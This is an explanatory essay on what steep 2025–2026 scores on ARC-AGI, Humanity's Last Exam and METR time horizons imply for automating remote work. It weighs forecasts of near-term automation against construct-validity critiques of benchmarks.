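# What rapid AI benchmark progress says about the automation of remote work

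## Benchmarks, remote work and the two readings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. The tasks may be exam questions, puzzles, software bugs to fix or documents to write. Since early 2025, the best systems have gone from near zero to near the maximum score on several benchmarks designed to be hard, and people who follow AI disagree about what this means for paid work. Some infer that AI will soon do most computer-based work about as well as a person can. Others think a benchmark score is weak evidence of how well AI can do any job.

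### How a score and a human baseline come about

The simplest score is the share of tasks that a system gets right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, including category theory, organic chemistry and the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. Each question has one short answer, and a second AI model compares the reply with it, so a fraction and the equivalent decimal both count. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop et al., 2025) requires no specialist knowledge. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

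Other scores need more care. ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the same team, puts the system into small video games with no instructions and no stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores each level of a game by how few actions the system needs:

level score = (h / a)²

The human baseline number of actions is h, the system's number is a, and the ratio h/a is capped at 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels weigh more, so a system that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game gets at most 40% for that game. The benchmark score is the average over all games. A score of 40% can therefore mean that a system completed every game but took more actions than the baseline, or that it left many games unfinished.

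A human baseline comes from giving people the same tasks, and the meaning of "human level" depends on how this is done. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. Humans can solve 100% of the benchmark in that sense, but individual attempts succeeded on 66% of the test grids. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two finished it. The baseline h is roughly the median among players who completed the level, so people who failed the level do not lower it. On Humanity's Last Exam, specialists supplied the answers in their own fields, and a perfect score would match a very large panel of such specialists, which no individual would come near.

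A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. On ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 forerunner of the two grid and game tests, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ten model releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5%. A benchmark can also saturate well below 100% if some of the answers in its key are wrong. The Center for AI Safety, which built Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, released a corrected edition in September 2026. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, researchers are to switch to that edition once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

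Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps. The scaffold (ARC Prize calls it a "harness") is the software that gives the model those tools and runs it in a loop. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold.

### How much work is remote

Remote cognitive work is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming, translation, and much of law and design. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, gives a rough idea of its size. Dingel and Neiman classified every occupation by whether people could do it at home, then counted the workers. They estimated that 37% of US jobs can be done at home and that these jobs pay 46% of all US wages. The share of such jobs is smaller in lower-income countries.

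The two economists regard 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, and just over 5% of Americans worked from home before the pandemic. Working at home is also not quite the same as working through a computer. If 37% is right, an AI that matched people at all the work that can be done from home would leave nearly two-thirds of US jobs outside its direct reach, but only a little more than half of wages.

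### Three steep curves

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the largest jump. The foundation tests models itself, on tasks it does not publish. The later scores on Humanity's Last Exam are for Anthropic's models. They come from the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and from a page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, like the benchmark, with notes on an earlier model.

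| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (released March 2025) | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | Chollet and colleagues |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | ARC Prize |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | ARC Prize |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 (released March 2026) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
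| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | ARC Prize |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% with the standard scaffold, 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models | ARC Prize |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100%, adapted scaffold | ARC Prize |
| Humanity's Last Exam (released January 2025) | January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Phan and colleagues |
| | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% without tools, 64.7% with tools | *Humanity's Last Exam* |
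| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% with tools | Anthropic |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from noise to near the top in thirteen months. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise, so o3's 3.0% shows no measurable ability. Whether GPT-6.2 has reached human level depends on the baseline. Its 95.8% is below the 100% of tasks that people solved collectively but far above the 66% success rate of individual attempts. Much smaller systems have made similar gains. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The winning programs run offline.

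ARC-AGI-3 scores followed a different pattern, staying below 1% for a while after release. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Within six months of launch, the best score with the standard scaffold had risen to 62.7%. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, but with the adapted scaffold, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

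The figures for Humanity's Last Exam are not directly comparable, because the January 2025 models answered without tools and Claude Fable 5.2 could use them. Tools added about eight points for Claude Mythos Preview, which took the test both ways. A fairer comparison uses only scores without tools, which rose from 8.0% to 56.8% in fifteen months. That is still a very steep increase. The top score on Scale's own leaderboard, which tests all models with the same procedure, is 54.8%.

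All three curves start near zero partly because the benchmark makers chose tasks that AI did poorly on. Phan and colleagues rejected any question that the models of the day could answer; out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed that filter and went on to human reviewers. Chollet and colleagues likewise looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A low first score mostly reflects that selection, so it is poor evidence of how far AI stood from human ability in general. The speed of the later rise is more informative.

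### Three meanings of "human-level replacement"

People who forecast that AI will replace remote workers may be making any of three claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

The most modest claim is that an AI does one well-specified task as well as a person would, after somebody else has chosen the task and gathered the material. The three benchmarks above all test tasks of this kind, but none of the tasks is paid work.

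A stronger claim is that AI can complete a whole project, taking a client's brief and returning a finished product that the client would accept and pay for. Performance on such projects can lag well behind exam results. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam but 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made of freelance projects. Its predecessor scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, so project scores are also rising quickly.

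The strongest claim is that an AI could hold a job for months without supervision. It would have to decide what to do next, keep track of what colleagues want, notice its own mistakes and cope when the work changes. A fixed set of tasks can test only part of this, because some of the job is finding out what the tasks are.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the gap between tasks and jobs. In February 2026 its writer gave AI agents three pieces of real work: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and moving a finished article onto two websites. None of the results was usable. Those agents are now several model generations old, so their failures don't show what current agents can do. The writer's forecast has held up better. It gave AI an even chance of managing each task by dates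 ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. The writer still did not conclude that the job would end then, because the human's work would shift to whatever AI did badly. For instance, if an AI drafts better podcast questions than the staff do, the staff can contribute by asking follow-up questions during the recording.

### The two readings

The automation reading is the view that steep benchmark curves show AI nearing human level across remote cognitive work within a few years. Its supporters point out that scores on tests with little in common, such as academic questions and wordless games, have risen over the same period, as one would expect if a general ability were improving. Harder replacement tests have also lasted less time. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. AI systems can also complete increasingly long tasks, measured by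 the time a skilled person would need. On this view, companies will train away the remaining weaknesses next, because they can make money from AI that does paid work. OpenAI comes close to this reasoning in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which moves directly from a list of saturated benchmarks to the claim that the model handles "the most demanding professional work".

The validity reading is the view that benchmark scores measure the ability to do a job too poorly to support that forecast. The objection is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written test on the rules of the road, for example, can show that someone knows the rules but is a poor test of driving. Epoch AI's writer explains that researchers want to run a benchmark quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with definite answers, while much office work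 is messy and has none. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, called GPT-6 Astra's result impressive in Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". The test makers concede part of the point. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and closed goals, and Phan and colleagues warned in advance that a high score on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. A person can hold the validity reading and still expect rapid automation on other evidence.

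The two readings are not the only possibilities. Scores may be sound while jobs change slowly, because employers have to reorganise work, check results and pay to run the model. That can be expensive: GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard scaffold cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Scores can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI argues in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the standard scaffold does this, and the gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% supports the claim. A score can even understate how well a model plays the games and still not establish whether it could keep a company's books, because the games are so unlike office work.

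## The case that steep curves foretell automated remote work

To get from rising scores to automated jobs, supporters of the automation reading need four premises:

1. The trend continues. The best AI systems go on improving at least as fast as they have recently.
2. The tests sample the skills that remote work needs. A system that does well on them therefore has most of what it takes to do the work.
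3. Developers can train whatever they can score. Once a program can mark a task, models soon learn to do it.
4. AI speeds up its own development, so progress gets faster as the systems get better.

If all four are true, AI will match people across remote cognitive work within a few years.

### How well the premises hold up

AI progress has sped up lately. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks it by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it had fallen to about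 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, by November 2026.

There are reasons to expect rapid progress to continue. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) revisits his March 2025 article, which identified four sources of improvement: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and better scaffolds. He argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. However, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would slow progress unless AI makes up the difference.

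Even if the trend continues, the date of automation is hard to predict. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes a well-known forecasting model with 33 parameters. One parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the one before, and changing it can move the predicted date when AI takes over coding from 2028 to 2049.

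The second premise has some direct support. Scores on very different tests have risen together, including the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. But AI's performance seems to depend heavily on how well the task is defined, even within one occupation. In March 2026, the best measured time horizon on METR's software tasks was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged that agents could already do more than a hundred hours of human work on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a compiler. If precise instructions make that much difference in programming, a test of precisely specified tasks could greatly overstate what AI can do in an ordinary office.

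The third premise concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Programming and mathematics suit this method because a program can run the code or check the answer. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. Progress sped up somewhat, but without very large jumps.

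Much office work has no automatic check. A person can mark a legal memo or a marketing plan, but this is slower and more expensive, and two experts may disagree. Some forecasters who expect automation soon also worry about this, including members of the AI Futures Project. In the group's August 2026 update, Eli Lifland guesses that problems with training data would delay the automation of coding a little. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks the main obstacle could be "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, sound judgment and doing what the user actually wants), neither of which a program can easily mark.

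The best outside evidence for the fourth premise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. The plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

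Faster coding also does not translate directly into faster research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case in which the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes up a share p of a team's time and AI makes it s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a team spends half its time on coding, making coding ten times faster makes the team 1.8 times as fast, and no coding speedup can more than double its output. To go further, AI has to take over the other half of the work too, including choosing which experiments to run.

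The argument depends most on premise 2. If progress slows, or AI adds little to research, automation comes later, perhaps by decades. But if the tests miss what remote work requires, AI could score 100% on all of them and companies would still need their bookkeepers. Premises 3 and 4 partly reduce this risk, since developers could build better tests and train on them, and automated researchers could find ways to teach the missing skills. Both remedies require someone to tell good office work from bad, often and cheaply enough to use those judgments for training.

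### From the "drop-in remote worker" to the forecasts of late 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He extrapolated the trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and added the gains from giving chatbots tools and longer-lasting memory. He expected something like a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027. It would join a company like a new hire, use the same messaging and software as its colleagues, and spend weeks completing a project alone. This would be the automation of a whole job, the strongest of the three meanings of replacement. Aschenbrenner also thought companies might be slow to use weaker systems, because integrating them into existing work takes effort. The economic effect could then arrive rather suddenly, with the first system that didn't need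 integrating, so on his account a lack of change in the labour market in 2026 is not evidence against automation the following year.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, who work together as the AI Futures Project. Its milestones concern AI research. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario depicts what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, though their median dates were later.

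The group has since changed its estimates several times, in both directions. Its main milestone for a while was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

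In August 2026 the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons, since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. It now gives most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date of spring 2028.

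Estimates of the current uplift differ. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its own figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the projected date by about a year, less than the 21-month delay from a doubling time of ten months instead of five.

The latest forecasts are much more aggressive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, use two milestones:

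- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would do better with only automated researchers than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The authors' estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

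Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had until then put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

The authors tried several methods, which gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extrapolate from measures of AI research, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, or how good the models are at choosing promising experiments. None directly measures bookkeeping, law or design. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, supplies the missing step by arguing that a company that has automated its research can use it to build better AI, and will soon have a system that can do everything else. The forecast for white-collar work therefore depends heavily on premise 4.

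METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest influence on the new dates. In the most aggressive version of the forecasting group's own model, from August, an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers had less than a 4% chance. A surprise that large is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it also means that the 2027 dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate, most of whose evidence is secret. Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

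### How earlier forecasts turned out

The strongest evidence that rapid benchmark progress foretells automated remote work is that people who expected slower progress have mostly been wrong. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd also scored his own forecasts. The table gives his main comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

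| Measure | Whose forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | His own | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | His own | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
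| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | Authors of *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Todd had predicted faster progress than most forecasters on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he thought too much in percentage points. A low score growing at a steady exponential rate takes no longer to go from 10% to 20% than from 2% to 4%.

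The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd counts one such problem as solved in September 2026.

The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a long-standing AI forecaster who now works at METR, are a useful check on this story because she has erred in both directions. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By 5 March, she had concluded that her prediction was much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

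She acknowledged that the measurement was shaky. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few long tasks and the model could do most of them. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. She also doubted whether time horizon would mean much beyond a few weeks of work, since people usually break long projects into shorter pieces.

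Kinniment and colleagues reported that by November 2026 METR had built new, harder tasks, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on them. The change of tasks makes a strict comparison impossible, but Cotra's January forecast now looks closer than her correction. Her forecasts for 2025, though, had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so careful forecasters don't always guess too low. Still, most of the large errors in 2026 have been underestimates, and past hype is not a good enough reason to expect the curves to flatten soon.

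### What revenue adds

A sceptic can accept all of this but object that underestimating progress on FrontierMath doesn't mean underestimating the automation of jobs, since few people earn a living by solving short mathematics problems with known answers. The same objection applies to the scoring of *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by early 2026 the measurable parts of the scenario had moved at 65% of the predicted pace, and the AI Futures Project later raised this to between 70% and 90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that the speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

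One of the scenario's authors replied to Second Thoughts that the leading companies' revenue had overtaken the forecast. This is a better answer than another benchmark would be, because customers can stop paying. Growth has also accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Cotra, whose benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, badly underestimated revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion at the end of that year, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

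Revenue also roughly tracks test scores. The AI Futures Project finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. But any two quantities that rise steeply over time will seem related, and the forecasters point out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

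These figures make it very hard to argue that benchmark gains are useless outside the tests. They are much weaker evidence that AI is replacing workers. A software company may pay the same amount for AI whether its programmers use it to work faster or it has let half of them go, and some of the revenue comes from people using chatbots at home. AI revenue is also still small compared with the cost of human labour. US employers pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages and salaries, and Dingel and Neiman estimate that 46% of that goes to jobs that people can do at home. Revenue of $100 billion, earned worldwide, is about 2% of US pay for those jobs. This comparison probably understates how much work AI does because, as Todd points out, competition keeps its price below its value.

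Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

### A panel that expects 2050

Most experts outside this circle give far later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters whether, before 2100, most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and if so, when (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

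Under the institute's demanding definition, the AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay the date. The Superhuman AI Researcher, by contrast, has to be good at only one kind of work and doesn't have to be commercially available.

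Differences in definition do not explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, even though it has to beat the best people in the world at virtually everything, a higher standard of skill than the panel's. The limits on cost and the wait for a majority of panellists to agree might account for a few years, but hardly for twenty. The two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve and how far its skills will carry over to other work.

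Progress has already outpaced the panel's short-range forecasts. Its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is only weak evidence that 2050 is too late, because the panel could be wrong about software tests and still be right about how long the hardest occupations will take to automate. The 2050 date is also a poor guide to when AI will take over most remote work, since an AI that could do 85% of the tasks in every office job, at a tenth of the cost of a person, would still not meet the panel's definition.

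## The case that benchmark scores do not measure the ability to do a job

Forecasts of automated remote work depend most on the assumption that benchmarks test the skills the work requires. Psychologists have studied for decades whether tests for people measure the skills they are meant to measure, and the main ideas in this section's argument come from their work.

### What makes a test valid

Psychologists use the word "construct" for a quality, such as legal ability or openness to experience, that they can't measure directly as they can height and must infer from what someone does. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to judge a test when there is no direct measurement to compare it with. One way is to look at how its results correlate with those of other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns,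 2026) gives the example of two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, which should rank models in much the same order and agree with each other more than either agrees with a geography quiz. If all three agree equally well, the first two may only be measuring how good a model is at benchmarks.

Samuel Messick later treated the various kinds of validity as parts of one question, which is whether the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. The same test can support one conclusion and not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which applies this approach to AI, recommends first deciding whether a claim is about a construct or about a criterion, meaning an observable outcome. Whether a model will pass next year's bar exam is a criterion, and its score on last year's exam is good evidence for that, but the claim that it could practise law needs much more evidence.

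*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also uses the bar exam as an example. Most US lawyers have to pass the exam before they can practise, and OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test-takers. Four kinds of validity help explain why that result means less for a model than for a person.

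| Kind of validity | What it requires | A person who passes | A model that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions cover the important parts of the work | The exam tests legal knowledge more than practical skill, but law school and past jobs give other evidence of skill | The exam has the same gap, and there is no law school or past job to fill it |
| Criterion | Scores go with a separate measure of the work | Researchers can compare scores with how well people later practise | Somebody has to give the model real legal work and have lawyers judge it |
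| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | High scorers should also have good law school grades | The model should do well on other legal tests, but it may have learned them all from the same texts |
| External | The result holds outside the exam room | Someone who can solve a tidy exam problem can usually solve it when a client describes it badly | A change of wording that a person would ignore can change the answer |

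Kearns cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrasing the questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted models' scores drastically.

### Why an exam reveals more about a person

The bar exam leaves out much of a lawyer's work, whether a person or a model takes it. Almost everyone who can pass it can also hold a conversation, remember last week's meeting and recognize when they don't know enough, so examiners don't need to test these abilities, but a model that passes may lack any of them.

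According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, people's scores on nearly all cognitive tests correlate positively, and a single statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. This factor also strongly predicts job performance across occupations. An employer can therefore learn something useful about an applicant from a short test that looks nothing like the job.

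Suppose a job needs skill A, which the test measures, and skill B, which it doesn't. If we measure both in standard deviations from the human average, and the correlation between them is r, then a simple linear prediction is

expected B = r × A

Suppose the correlation r between an exam skill A and an untested job skill B is 0.6. People who score two standard deviations above average on A will then average about 1.2 above on B, so an employer can estimate B by testing only A. But r describes people, whose skills developed together through similar lives and schooling. A developer can train a model to score four standard deviations above average on A without improving B. The formula would still predict 2.4 for B, better than about 99% of people. It could also underestimate a model that does badly on exams but is good at the untested part of the work.

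Exam writers also try out candidate questions on samples of students and use the results to build the exam, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*. A question that separates strong students from weak ones may not do the same for AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

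AI models do seem to have different combinations of skills from people. In February 2026 Epoch AI cited a finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for METR's main set of software tasks. With a 100-fold gap, a model that could manage five hours of programming could manage only three minutes of clicking around a screen. No human programmer has such a large gap between the two skills. But both time horizons were doubling roughly twice a year. A 40-fold to 100-fold gap is five to seven doublings, so at that rate computer use was about three years behind. In this case, a weakness that the main tasks missed would delay automation but not prevent it.

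*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places people and AI models on the same four scales. By summer 2026, models had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though according to the paper this may mostly reflect how much they can recall. As agents, they were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed average people but not experts. If the trend stays linear, they will overtake the top groups in 2027 and 2028. A model's best scores are therefore a bad guide to its weakest skills, though those are improving quickly too.

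### Benchmarks that claim to be general

AI researchers were criticising their own tests before chatbots became popular. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected that their field treated a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI, and argued that these had poor construct validity as measures of general progress. By then, some language models had already beaten average human accuracy on tests of language understanding, but none could have done an office job.

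Bean and colleagues checked how common such problems are. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire on what it was meant to measure, what the tasks were, how they were scored and what its creators claimed.

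| Weakness | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 22% |
| A definition, but a contested one | 48% of those with a definition |
| No complete real-world tasks | Over 90% |
| No comparison with a more realistic setting | 69% |
| No comparison with a human baseline | 68% |
| No evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 47% |
| No statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 84% |

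In addition, 41% of the benchmarks scored answers only by exact match with an answer key, and at least 27% took some of their tasks from whatever data was easy to get. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The shortage of realistic tasks is a serious problem for a forecast about bookkeepers' work, while disagreement over the definition of reasoning need not affect that forecast. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks included any comparison that could show whether a good score carries over to more realistic conditions.

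The review doesn't cover Humanity's Last Exam or the two newer ARC-AGI tests, all of which came out after 2024. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The review is good evidence that AI researchers have often overstated what their tests show, but each newer benchmark needs to be checked separately.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor argue

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between AI methods, the products that people build with them, and the adoption of those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, however fast the methods improve. They think benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in products.

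One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem. The tool was much simpler than a modern language model, but its failure was one of external validity, which the company's accuracy figures didn't reveal.

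Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers. Preparing a legal filing is harder to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more. They think the only sure way to find out whether AI is useful for such work is to build the product and try it with professionals. In 2025, studies of that kind usually found modest benefits, mostly from helping people rather than replacing them.

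The same difficulty affects forecasts. Forecasters need questions with unambiguous outcomes, so they often use exams. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance of happening by 2040, but that estimate is of little use for predicting the automation of office jobs.

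The claim that measurable tasks matter less is plausible for law but weaker for programming, where the work is very valuable and computers can check much of it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impact on real software engineering seemed modest. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is out of date, at least at the leading AI companies.

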